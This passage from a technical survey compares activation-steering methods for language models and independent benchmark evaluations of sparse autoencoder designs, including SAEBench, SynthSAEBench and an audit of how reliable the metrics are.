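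Now suppose the two texts in each pair have the same length. The rude texts are at (0, 0), (1, 0), (3, 0) and (4, 0), and each polite text is at its rude partner's position plus (0, 1). Every difference is then (0, 1), as is their average. LAT flips the sign of every other difference, which gives (0, 1) and (0, −1). These vary only along the second coordinate, so LAT now also gives (0, 1). A version in *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, gives the same result, because it subtracts each pair's midpoint from its two activations and leaves only (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5).

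Small changes to the method can remove this agreement. PCA on the raw activations still gives (1, 0), because length varies more than politeness across the eight texts. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025) describes a version of LAT that subtracts the average difference from every difference before PCA. Without the sign flips, this subtraction makes all four differences zero, so PCA finds no direction.

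### The argument for difference in means

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, generalise from this kind of case. In their idealised setting, every pair differs by the same vector:

h⁺ = h⁻ + v*

When every difference equals v*, difference in means recovers v* exactly. The paper argues that the differences then have no first principal component, because they have no variance, and that PCA on the activations finds whatever varies most, which may be unrelated to the behaviour. A trained classifier may get the direction roughly right but the length wrong.

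They then drop the assumption of a constant difference and look for the vector that minimises the average of

‖h⁺ − h⁻ − v‖²

The theorem states that the best v, the one that minimizes the average squared distance between a steered negative example (h⁻ + v) and its positive partner (h⁺), is the average of h⁺ − h⁻. This holds for any distribution of pairs, as long as the averages are finite.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that the mean is the best vector for steering. The mean of any set of vectors minimises the average squared distance to them, so the result follows directly from the choice of objective. That objective measures distance between activations, not change in behaviour, and it weights all directions equally, as an SAE's reconstruction error does. If the model relies more on some directions than on others, a vector slightly further from the positive examples could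 steer better.

The objective also covers only negative examples, whereas users normally steer every input. Im and Li found that when the model already preferred the desired answer, adding the difference in means lowered that answer's probability on all seven of their datasets, by 7 to 53 percentage points. They did not test how well the vectors work on new kinds of input.

Im and Li's objections to the rival recipes apply only to some versions. As the example showed, PCA can handle identical differences if alternate signs are flipped, as the original LAT does for behaviours. The complaint about the vector's length matters only if nobody tunes the steering strength α. Im and Li tuned it only up to 3, which may have been too low for a classifier's vector scaled to one standard deviation. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), which introduced this scaling, settled on 15 for probe weights, but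 it steered individual attention heads, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

There is a better argument against steering with probe weights. Suppose polite and rude texts differ on average by (1, 1), and that within each group the first coordinate has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1. The standard formula for separating two such groups is the Fisher discriminant,

w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ

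where Δμ is the difference in means and Σ describes the variation within the groups. Here it gives (0.25, 1). A probe should discount the first coordinate because it is noisy. But politeness still moves both coordinates equally, so a vector meant to imitate politeness should be (1, 1).

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, put the two recipes into one formula:

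w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, Σ hardly matters and the formula gives the difference in means. As λ shrinks towards zero, the formula approaches the Fisher discriminant, provided there are enough examples to estimate Σ. The experiments covered many values of λ on three language models, with steering strengths set so that each direction disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best direction for probing was.

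However, the difference in means was not always the best steering vector. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had a 27 to 56 per cent stronger effect, though this advantage shrank or disappeared when probing and steering used matched texts. Difference in means is therefore a sensible default, but neither the theorem nor this experiment shows that it is the best possible vector.

Probe weights and the difference in means sometimes point in the same direction. According to *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), the Fisher discriminant matches the difference in means, Δμ, exactly when Δμ is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning that Σ scales it without changing its direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which both groups spread out equally in every direction. Im and Li add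 that if a classifier starts with all its weights at zero, its first training step points exactly along the difference in means, so a probe that has barely trained is still close to that direction.

Steering vectors that point in different directions could have the same effect. If J describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in an activation, steering with vector v at strength α changes the outputs by about αJv. Adding any vector u with Ju = 0 to v leaves αJv unchanged. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, use this to argue that behaviour alone cannot identify a single correct vector.

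They also compared difference in means with a first principal component on five traits in two models. The cosine similarities between the resulting vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite one, yet scores for the traits differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. This is weak evidence that the methods are interchangeable, because two vectors that barely affected the model would also produce similar scores. That seems the more likely explanation for the pair at −0.54, since its vectors point in partly opposite directions. J also varies with the prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another.

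### Where and how to apply the vector

ActAdd and CAA add their vectors to the residual stream. The method in *Inference-Time Intervention*, usually called ITI, steers attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Li et al. trained a probe on every head of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, kept the 48 heads whose probes best separated true answers from false ones, and shifted their outputs:

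h ← h + Σₖ Qₖ(aₖ + ασₖθₖ)

Here aₖ is the output of head k, and Qₖ is the matrix that writes this output into the residual stream. The unit vector θₖ is the steering direction for that head, and σₖ is how much the head's activations normally vary along it. Li et al. used probes to choose the heads, but by default they took θₖ from a difference in means. Im and Li use the name ITI for steering with classifier weights, so their comparison does not test the version Li et al. preferred.

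Multiplying out the brackets shows how close ITI is to the other methods. The terms Qₖaₖ are what the model would compute anyway, so ITI adds only

αΣₖσₖQₖθₖ

This sum does not depend on the input, so ITI adds one constant vector to the residual stream at each layer where it steers, and choosing heads is a way of choosing v. Li et al. point out that a user can store these constant vectors permanently in the model's weights.

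Some variants change the operation. *Representation Engineering* considered three in 2023. One was addition. Another removes the part of an activation that lies along v:

h ← h − (h · v / ‖v‖²)v

The last pushes an activation further in whichever direction it already leans:

h ← h + sign(h · v)v

Later methods rotate the activation, because addition changes its length as well as its direction. Spherical Steering is one of the methods that Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested. It turns the activation towards a target without changing its length. If φ is the angle between h and a target v of length one, a rotation of this kind has the form

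h ← ‖h‖ × [sin((1 − t)φ) × h/‖h‖ + sin(tφ) × v] / sin φ

where t runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (all the way to v). Suppose h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v = (1, 0). Rotating halfway gives about (4.5, 2.2), still of length 5. Adding 5v gives (8, 4), which points in exactly the same direction but has a length of 8.9. Rotation therefore amounts to addition followed by rescaling, with a strength that depends on the activation.

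Preserving the length of activations may matter less than it seems. Most language models rescale activations before each layer processes them, so the extra length from adding a vector mainly makes later layers' updates smaller by comparison. The variants also often use the same steering direction as earlier methods. Spherical Steering rotates activations towards a difference in means, and *Selective Steering* (2026), which also preserves length, computes its vector the same way.

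### Adaptive, trained and generated interventions

CAA pushes every token equally hard, whether or not the push is useful there. PSR, a method from 2026, multiplies the vector by a gate:

h ← h + α g(h) v

The gate g(h) is a number that depends on the current activation, so the steering strength can vary from token to token. Training sets both the gate and the direction. The sign rule in *Representation Engineering* was already a crude gate, with two settings and no training.

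The recipes described so far mostly find v by examining activations, without checking what the model writes when someone adds it. Other methods train the vector on that outcome:

v = the vector that minimises L(text produced with h + αv)

The methods differ mainly in the loss, L, which scores the steered model's output. ReFT-r1 trains one direction both to detect a concept and to make the model express it. RePS uses preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons between better and worse responses. Training steering vectors on output is older than ActAdd. Subramani, Suresh and Peters optimised steering vectors in 2022, and Turner and colleagues presented ActAdd as a way to avoid that optimisation. The newer methods are therefore partly a return to an earlier approach, with better objectives.

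All these methods need a new vector for each concept. HyperSteer instead trains a separate network H to produce the vector from a description:

h ← h + αH(description, activations)

The user names a concept in ordinary language and does not have to collect examples of it. FLAS, which also takes a description, trains a network f that moves the activation in several small steps of size ε:

h ← h + εf(h, description), repeated

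Because f is recomputed from the current activation before each step, the path can bend. ODESteer also moves the activation in steps, but it learns a separate path for each concept from positive and negative examples.

### How many combinations researchers have tried

Yang and colleagues also compiled a catalogue of 33 steering methods, marking which of ten attributes each one has. It lists 17 of them as published in 2026. Of the 33 methods, 26 start from contrasting examples of a concept, and 18 change the activation along a single direction. The methods have only about 23 different combinations of attributes, and 16 methods share their combination with at least one other.

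| Attributes | Methods that share them |
|---|---|
| Contrasting examples, single direction | difference in means, CAA, LAT, linear probe, ReFT-r1, RePS |
| Contrasting examples, single direction, adaptive strength | PSR, CLAS |
| Contrasting examples, single direction, transformed activation space | HiDRA, INNSteer |
| Contrasting examples, rotation | Spherical Steering, Selective Steering |
| Contrasting examples, several steps | ODESteer, FlowSteer |
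| Single direction only | PCA on positive examples, SSV (a trained vector) |

These counts are only a rough guide to duplication. The catalogue lists difference in means and CAA separately, although CAA's vector is a difference in means. It also puts RePS and CAA under separate headings, but all ten of their attributes are the same, even though RePS trains on the model's output and CAA only averages activations.

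A more useful test is whether adding a constant vector at the right layers could have the same effect. It could for CAA, LAT, probe weights and ITI, which are different ways to find a good v for the same formula, so switching between them changes a detail. PSR and FLAS are a different kind of method because their effect depends on the activation they act on, which no constant vector can reproduce. A constant vector can't reproduce rotation either, but rotation is a smaller step because only the strength and length depend on the activation.

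ReFT-r1 and RePS fail the test, but they change more than details. They use different evidence, namely what the model writes, so they can correct for a direction that describes a concept well but steers badly. HyperSteer also requires the user to supply a description instead of a set of examples.

The step from ActAdd to CAA is also only a change of detail by this test, though such changes can have large effects. In the two-dimensional example, replacing the mean with a principal component rotated the vector by 90 degrees.

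## Independent comparisons of sparse autoencoder variants

A head-to-head test can rank the SAE variants more fairly than their original papers could, because one team trains them all on the same activations, at a range of sparsity levels, and scores them with the same code.

### SAEBench

The largest such test is SAEBench. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs: ReLU, Gated, TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and P-annealing, which gradually changes the ReLU SAE's sparsity penalty during training. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and reconstructed activations from the middle of two language models, Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. For each design and size, they aimed for six L0 values between 20 and 640. All the SAEs trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. These choices make 252 combinations, so most of them probably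 got only one training run.

The team then scored the SAEs on eight metrics.

| Metric | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a latent from examples and then use the description to predict which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | How accurately a classifier can detect a labelled concept, such as a text's topic, from a single latent |
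| Feature absorption | How much of the information about a word's first letter has moved from its main latents to others |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether switching off 20 latents for an unwanted signal, such as gender, helps a biased classifier recognise the intended one, such as profession |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether switching off the latents for one class harms detection of that class and leaves other classes alone |
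| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can change one fact and spare related ones, for example moving Paris to Japan while Parisians still speak French |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes hazardous biology knowledge without harming other knowledge |

Several of these are still proxy metrics. Unlearning and SCR come closest to something a user might want done. The SCR score is

(accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (best accuracy − accuracy before)

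where the best accuracy is that of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. If a biased classifier gets 60 per cent of professions right, removal raises this to 72, and the best accuracy is 90, the score is 12/30, or 0.4. A negative score means that removing the latents made the classifier worse.

SAEBench is less independent than it looks, because its authors include Neel Nanda, who helped design four of the SAEs it tests, and Adam Karvonen, who worked on both P-annealing and Matryoshka. Only the ReLU and TopK SAEs came from other people. The team did not simply favour its own work, since P-annealing came second to last on reconstruction. But the original Matryoshka study used tests from SAEBench on the same language model, so the two studies do not independently confirm each other.

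### Reconstruction and the other metrics

For dictionaries of 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B with an L0 below 100, the ranking by loss recovered, from best to worst, was BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and ReLU. At L0 values between 100 and 500, most of the variants performed about equally well, and only P-annealing and ReLU were still clearly worse.

This order mostly agrees with the original papers, which also found that Gated beats ReLU, JumpReLU beats Gated, and BatchTopK beats TopK. The exception is that JumpReLU matched or slightly beat TopK in its own paper but came just behind it in SAEBench. The original gap was small, and the JumpReLU team used a larger model and sixteen times as much training data, so the reversal is not very surprising.

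The designs ranked quite differently on the other metrics. Matryoshka was fifth on reconstruction but scored best on five of the eight metrics (absorption, sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL) at L0 values between about 40 and 200. It often lost this lead above 200. Its advantage was large on absorption and SCR, at 30 to 40 per cent. All six newer designs beat ReLU on absorption, SCR, TPP, RAVEL and loss recovered.

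The designs differed much less on sparse probing and automated interpretability. Sparse-probing scores fell in a narrow range, and the highest came from wide ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200. Karvonen and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs on an untrained, randomly initialised copy of Pythia-1B. Their interpretability scores were only slightly lower than those of SAEs trained on the finished model. A high interpretability score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found anything the language model uses.

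The differences between designs were clearer with larger dictionaries. As dictionaries grew, scores for loss recovered and interpretability generally improved for every design, but absorption got worse, and most designs also got worse at SCR. Matryoshka's absorption rose only slightly, and its SCR score generally improved. The decline also appeared in Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs with up to a million latents. A researcher who judged only by reconstruction would choose the largest dictionary, which often separated concepts less well.

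The Matryoshka advantage on SCR did not appear on Pythia-160M, although the reconstruction results were similar on both models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that small models may not represent concepts such as professions well enough for the test to work. This is plausible, but it means the main evidence for Matryoshka in SAEBench comes from one layer of one language model.

### A second group runs the same tests

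*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, October 2026) reports results from SAEBench's tests and has no authors in common with SAEBench. The study examines how much data an SAE needs, not which design is best, but its results allow a comparison because the group trained four designs with the same framework and published every score. The table below gives the results for Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 latents, 500 million training tokens and an L0 close to 80. Higher is better except for absorption, which is converted here from the published "1 − absorption".

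| Score | ReLU | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 84.0 | 80.2 | 83.0 | 80.1 |
| Loss recovered | 0.964 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.985 |
| Absorption | 0.274 | 0.093 | 0.135 | 0.007 |
| SCR | 0.207 | 0.354 | 0.325 | 0.459 |
| TPP | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.045 | 0.130 |
| RAVEL | 0.484 | 0.573 | 0.572 | 0.560 |
| Sparse probing | 0.806 | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.806 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.849 | 0.821 | 0.822 | 0.849 |
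| Unlearning | 0.041 | 0.065 | 0.090 | 0.034 |

The main SAEBench findings hold up. The three newer designs beat ReLU on the same five metrics as before, and again at an L0 of about 160. Matryoshka has by far the best absorption, SCR and TPP scores, but slightly weaker reconstruction than BatchTopK. On sparse probing and interpretability, ReLU matches Matryoshka and beats the other two.

Each column comes from a single SAE, so small gaps mean little. The same BatchTopK design trained on 5, 25, 50 and 500 million tokens scored 0.732, 0.787, 0.729 and 0.765 on sparse probing. That spread is about as large as the gap between JumpReLU and the two leaders in the sparse-probing row, and larger than any other gap between designs in that row. BatchTopK's SCR scores varied much less, from 0.352 to 0.366, so Matryoshka's SCR lead of 0.105 over BatchTopK is unlikely to be due to chance variation in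 training.

BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed almost identically. With 5 million training tokens, JumpReLU recovered 0.002 or 0.003 less of the loss than BatchTopK in all four settings (two dictionary sizes and two L0 targets). With 50 million and 500 million tokens, their scores matched to three decimal places in every setting. This fits the earlier suggestion that JumpReLU needs longer training. Training length doesn't fully explain the SAEBench order, because those SAEs also had 500 million tokens. But SAEBench tested L0 values down to 20, where the designs differ more, while the lowest target here was 80.

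Ghosh and colleagues only partly reproduced one SAEBench finding. When they increased the dictionary to 65,536 latents, Matryoshka's SCR score fell from 0.459 to 0.433 at an L0 of 80, and from 0.442 to 0.352 at an L0 of 160. Its lead over BatchTopK still grew, but only because BatchTopK's score fell further.

Matryoshka's SCR advantage was again missing on Pythia-160M. Its scores were negative in all four settings, from −0.154 to −0.386, so removing the chosen latents made the classifier worse. BatchTopK's scores were also negative. JumpReLU scored 0.204 and 0.162 at a target L0 of 80, but −0.119 and 0.046 at 160. The SAEs missed their L0 targets by a wide margin on this model, so the comparison is rough, but it does suggest that the Pythia result in SAEBench was not due to chance.

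### Tests where the true features are known

Nobody knows which features a language model uses, so every score above measures an SAE's quality indirectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) avoided this problem in *SynthSAEBench* by generating artificial activations from features they had chosen. They also wanted a less noisy test than SAEBench, which Chanin had worked on, because they thought its scores varied too much between runs to separate similar designs.

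Their benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each feature has its own direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features that are present, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant vector. On average 34 features are present at a time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built in three properties that they expect real models to have:

- Some features are much more common than others. The base rates run from 40 per cent of inputs down to 0.05 per cent.
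- Some features tend to appear together.
- About two-thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature such as "poodle" can appear only if a general one such as "dog" does.

The researchers trained five SAE designs: ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit. They gave each SAE 4,096 latents, reasoning that a real SAE probably has fewer latents than the model has features. They set target L0 values between 15 and 45 and ran five seeds at each. An automatic controller adjusted the sparsity penalty of the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs during training so that all the designs ended close to the same L0.

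Besides reconstruction, they measured how closely the latents' directions match the true features and how well each latent detects its feature. Nobody can measure either one directly on a language model. The first measure is the average cosine similarity after pairing each latent with a different feature. The second is the F1 score, which combines the share of a latent's firings that are correct with the share of the feature's appearances that it detects.

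Matryoshka did best on both measures, although its reconstructions were poor. Its F1 score peaked at about 0.88, well short of perfect detection. JumpReLU did slightly worse than BatchTopK on both measures at high L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could not explain this gap between two such closely related designs.

This is good evidence that a design can reconstruct less well and still find better features, but weaker evidence that Matryoshka would find better features in a language model. Matryoshka's nested dictionaries suit data in which general features contain specific ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose how much of their data would have that structure, and they acknowledge that nobody knows the right amount.

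### Why Matching Pursuit reconstructs so well

Matching Pursuit had the opposite result to Matryoshka, with the best reconstruction of the five designs and poor scores on both measures of feature quality. The reason lies in how it chooses latents. An ordinary SAE computes all its latents at once from the activation. A Matching Pursuit SAE picks one at a time. It starts with the whole activation as the remainder r, finds the latent whose direction d (of length one) overlaps most with r, and subtracts that part:

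r ← r − (d · r)d

It then repeats the step on what is left. The squared length of the remainder is the reconstruction error, and each step changes it to

‖r − (d · r)d‖² = ‖r‖² − (d · r)²

Every pick therefore reduces the error whenever d overlaps with r at all, whether or not the latent's concept is present.

Suppose the activation is (1, 0) because a single feature with that direction is present. The dictionary has two latents, with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8), and neither matches the feature. The SAE picks the first latent first, since its overlap with the activation is larger (0.8), and this reduces the squared error from 1 to 0.36. The remainder, (0.36, −0.48), lies exactly along the second latent's direction, so picking that latent reduces the error to zero. The reconstruction is perfect even though the SAE hasn't learned the feature and uses two latents to represent it.

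In superposition, feature directions overlap by accident, so some latent usually happens to fit part of the remainder. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this explanation by representing the same 16,384 features in fewer dimensions, which increases the overlap. Matching Pursuit's reconstructions improved while the other designs' got worse, as expected, but its latents matched the true features less closely and detected them less well.

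They suggest that more flexible encoders are likely to overfit in this way, which would help explain why the simple encoder of an ordinary SAE has been hard to beat. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) provides a counterexample. Its method, ConSDL, also replaces the encoder with a search for the best latents for each input. ConSDL recovered the true features almost perfectly on synthetic data, and did about as well as ordinary SAEs at sparse probing on real language models. But the synthetic data had no hierarchies or built-in correlations, which probably made it an easier test than SynthSAEBench.

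Choi and colleagues also found that an older design recovered features better than a newer one in one case. On synthetic data with 6,144 equally common features, the average similarity between learned and true directions was 0.970 for ReLU and 0.810 for TopK. With 12,288 features, both recovered the directions poorly (0.367 for ReLU and 0.181 for TopK), but TopK explained 40 per cent of the variance in the activations and ReLU only 27 per cent. The test is not closely matched, because the ReLU SAEs used more active latents, but it shows again that the design with the better reconstruction can have the worse dictionary.

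### Whether the ranking holds elsewhere

Choi and colleagues compared their method with six existing SAE designs on two small language models and two vision models, with three seeds for each setting. In their sparse-probing test, all the designs had an L0 of about 128. For the language models, they used 113 classification tasks and measured AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. When the probe used a single latent, ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka scored between 0.70 and 0.73 on Pythia-160M, and 0.74 or 0.75 on GPT-2 small. Matryoshka did not lead on either model, and Matching Pursuit scored 0.67 on both, which fits the SynthSAEBench result.

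The order was almost reversed on the vision models. For CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, Matching Pursuit scored 0.49 and ReLU 0.48 on a related measure, followed by TopK at 0.46, BatchTopK at 0.45 and Matryoshka at 0.42. The gaps were smaller on the other vision model, DINOv2, but ReLU came first of the five and Matryoshka last. Scores varied by at most 0.01 between seeds, so the order on CLIP is probably real. Choi and colleagues had no obvious reason to favour one older design over another, although they were promoting a rival method.

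Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, compared eight SAE designs on OthelloGPT, a small model trained to predict Othello moves. They found that illegal moves tend to change the model's activations less than legal ones, and used this to detect illegal moves without labels. They then tried the same detector on SAE latents. At default settings, the designs' L0 values ranged from 33 to 1,808, which would have made any comparison meaningless, so for each design they chose the SAE with an L0 nearest to 219. This narrowed the range to 184–260.

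Gated did best, with an AUROC of about 0.75, compared with 0.68 for the raw activations. TopK and BatchTopK had reconstructed better than Gated in SAEBench, so the order changed here as well. This test deserves little weight as a ranking, though, because it has one detection task and includes neither JumpReLU nor Matryoshka. Cao and colleagues also took five of the SAEs from an earlier project, which had trained them on differently scaled activations.

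The next table lists the best existing design in each comparison, leaving out ConSDL.

| Study | Test | Best existing design |
|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues | Reconstruction on Gemma 2 2B, L0 below 100 | BatchTopK |
| Karvonen and colleagues | SCR on Gemma 2 2B | Matryoshka |
| Ghosh and colleagues | SCR on Gemma 2 2B | Matryoshka |
| Ghosh and colleagues | SCR on Pythia-160M, target L0 of 80 | JumpReLU |
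| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Reconstruction of synthetic data | Matching Pursuit |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Match with the true features | Matryoshka |
| Choi and colleagues | Single-latent probing, language models | BatchTopK (tied) |
| Choi and colleagues | Single-latent probing, CLIP | Matching Pursuit |
| Choi and colleagues | Single-latent probing, DINOv2 | ReLU |
| Cao and colleagues | Detecting illegal moves in OthelloGPT | Gated |

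A researcher therefore can't pick one SAE design as the best in general. Someone who wants to remove an unwanted signal from Gemma 2 2B has good reason to choose a Matryoshka SAE, but that choice may be wrong for a smaller model or a vision model.

### Large steps, small steps and what reconstruction predicts

The designs that replaced ReLU were a large improvement on it. In Ghosh and colleagues' Gemma results at an L0 of about 80, the ReLU SAE failed to recover 3.6 per cent of the loss, compared with 1.3 per cent for BatchTopK. Increasing the training data a hundredfold helped much less, raising the share of loss that ReLU recovered from 0.956 to 0.964, still below the 0.979 that BatchTopK reached with the smaller amount. The newer designs also scored better on absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL, but not on single-latent probing or interpretability.

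Among the newer designs, reconstruction predicted the other metrics poorly. In SAEBench, Gated recovered more of the loss than P-annealing, but P-annealing consistently had less feature absorption. If researchers had kept only variants that improved reconstruction, they would have rejected Matryoshka and perhaps adopted Matching Pursuit.

The other metrics don't fully agree with each other either. Chanin later found that SAEBench's metrics produced moderately similar rankings of clearly different designs, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Among versions of Matryoshka, the average correlation was only 0.08, and some of the metrics were unreliable. A head-to-head test can therefore detect a change as large as the one from ReLU to BatchTopK much more easily than a small adjustment to an existing design.

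Even a reliable small gap between variants might come from training rather than design. While preparing SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that about 200 of a JumpReLU SAE's 4,096 latents died under the usual settings. Raising the initial thresholds and latent norms revived most of them. Replacing the extra loss term for dead latents with the one Gao and colleagues developed for TopK improved JumpReLU at every L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also wrote a new version of that term for Matryoshka, which helped most at low L0. Neither change to the loss altered how the SAE selects its latents, so a design that comes second in one study may only need a better training method.

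## Whether the benchmarks can detect small gains

In May 2026, Chanin audited SAEBench's metrics to find the smallest gap between SAEs they can detect. The audit covers sparse probing, automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. It also covers sae-probes, a newer form of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five and tunes each classifier by cross-validation. It leaves out unlearning, which needs a chat model, and absorption, which Chanin regards as a test for one fault.

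The audit scores one SAE repeatedly, compares scores with known features, and follows SAEs through training. All three steps are needed because a metric can give the same score every time and still measure the wrong thing.

### Scoring one autoencoder five times

Chanin ran each metric five times on a public JumpReLU SAE with about 65,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random seed. The seed affects details such as which latents a language model has to describe. Since the SAE stayed the same, any difference between a metric's five scores is noise.

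Suppose repeated scores have a standard deviation of s. The difference between single scores for two equally good SAEs then has a standard deviation of √2 × s. If s were known exactly, 95 per cent of such differences would be smaller than 1.96 × √2 × s, or 2.77s. Five scores give only a rough estimate of s, so Chanin replaced 1.96 with 2.78, the value from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

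minimum reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

For one-latent sparse probing, s is 0.009 and the minimum reliable difference is 0.035. The table shows selected results. The number of latents is how many the classifier uses in the probing tests and how many the test switches off in SCR and TPP.

| Metric | Average score | s | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
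| RAVEL, disentanglement score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

With 10 latents, TPP's minimum reliable difference is larger than its average score. A single run therefore could not reliably distinguish this SAE from one that scores zero.

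In Ghosh and colleagues' Gemma results, BatchTopK's lead of 0.017 over JumpReLU on one-latent sparse probing is only half the minimum reliable difference, while Matryoshka's lead of 0.041 over BatchTopK just exceeds it. These thresholds are approximate because s varied by up to a factor of about two among the four SAEs Chanin scored this way.

Averaging several scores for each SAE reduces the noise. Chanin's formula gives a minimum reliable difference of about 2.27s with three scores per SAE and about 1.46s with five. The paper states 1.6s and 1.0s, which do not follow from its formula. For one-latent sparse probing, five scores per SAE would lower the minimum reliable difference from 0.035 to 0.013.

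But repeated scoring compares only two particular SAEs. Training the same design again with a different seed produces a different SAE with a different score, and the threshold does not account for this variation. Showing that one design is better than another therefore also requires several training runs of each.

### Comparing scores with known features

For the second part, Chanin trained 35 SAEs (five designs at seven sparsity levels) on the artificial activations of SynthSAEBench and built artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real text, so this part could not test them. Chanin then calculated the rank correlation between each metric and how closely the SAEs' directions matched the true features.

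Sparse probing did fairly well. Its correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.70 with one latent and from 0.49 to 0.87 with 16, depending on the type of task. But with 16 latents, almost every SAE scored above 0.99 on the simplest tasks, even though their match with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A better SAE could hardly have scored higher on those tasks.

TPP with 10 latents had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how well the SAEs matched the true features. The correlation was 0.42 when the test used rarer features that the SAEs were too small to be expected to learn, although a good metric should have shown no relation there.

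SCR's result depended on how many latents the test switched off. The correlation was 0.65 with 10 latents, −0.15 with 100 and −0.64 with 500, so at the highest setting the better SAEs tended to score worse. Chanin also built a perfect SAE, with the first 4,096 true features as its latents and exactly the right activations. Even with 10 latents, it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR, so a researcher who chose designs by SCR could reject a perfect one.

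SCR was also inconsistent when Chanin changed the artificial data, for example by making features fire more often. With 10 latents, its correlation ranged from 0.90 on one version to −0.10 on another. These figures are imprecise because each altered version had only five trained SAEs, and with five, swapping one neighbouring pair in the ranking lowers a perfect correlation to 0.90.

The case against SCR is strong when the test switches off 50 or more latents, but weaker when it switches off fewer. With 10 latents, SCR's correlation on the main dataset is 0.65, similar to that of one-latent sparse probing, which Chanin recommends. Karvonen and colleagues based their discussion of SCR on 20 latents, where the correlation was still positive.

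SCR and TPP also detected a fault that the probing metrics missed. Chanin took a real SAE with 16,384 latents and shuffled its decoder, so that each latent had another latent's direction. Sparse probing barely changed, from 0.858 to 0.857, and automated interpretability stayed at 0.790, because neither uses the decoder. SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero, TPP to almost zero, and RAVEL from 0.697 to 0.290. If researchers stop using SCR and TPP, RAVEL will be the only one of the six audited metrics that can detect a bad decoder.

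### Following autoencoders through training

In the third part, Chanin scored SAEs repeatedly during training, reasoning that a useful score should rise as an SAE trains. The first group was two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs, with L0 values of 50 and 100, each trained on 1.5 billion tokens with 28 checkpoints. Reconstruction, both kinds of probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL's disentanglement score all improved. SCR and TPP fell in all four SAEs when the test switched off 50 or more latents. With 10 switched off, TPP rose, but SCR fell in both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

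Chanin treats a falling score as a clear fault in the metric, but an SAE could also get worse at separating concepts as it trains, because training rewards feature absorption. This would explain why SCR with 10 latents fell in the BatchTopK SAEs but not in the Matryoshka ones, which resist absorption. Ghosh and colleagues provide some support for this explanation, since their SAEs trained on less data often had less absorption than those trained on 500 million tokens. But absorption can't explain why SCR was negatively correlated with the true features at high settings. Together, the falling scores and the negative correlation make a convincing case against SCR with 50 or more latents.

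The metrics also differed in how well they separated the four SAEs. For each metric, Chanin divided the spread between the SAEs' average scores by the jitter between checkpoints. This ratio was about 14 for reconstruction error, between 5 and 7 for sae-probes, 4.2 for one-latent sparse probing, between 3.5 and 3.9 for SCR with up to 20 latents, and 1.8 for automated interpretability. SCR therefore separated these designs more clearly than automated interpretability did. Reconstruction is the easiest quality to measure precisely, but it predicts the other metrics poorly.

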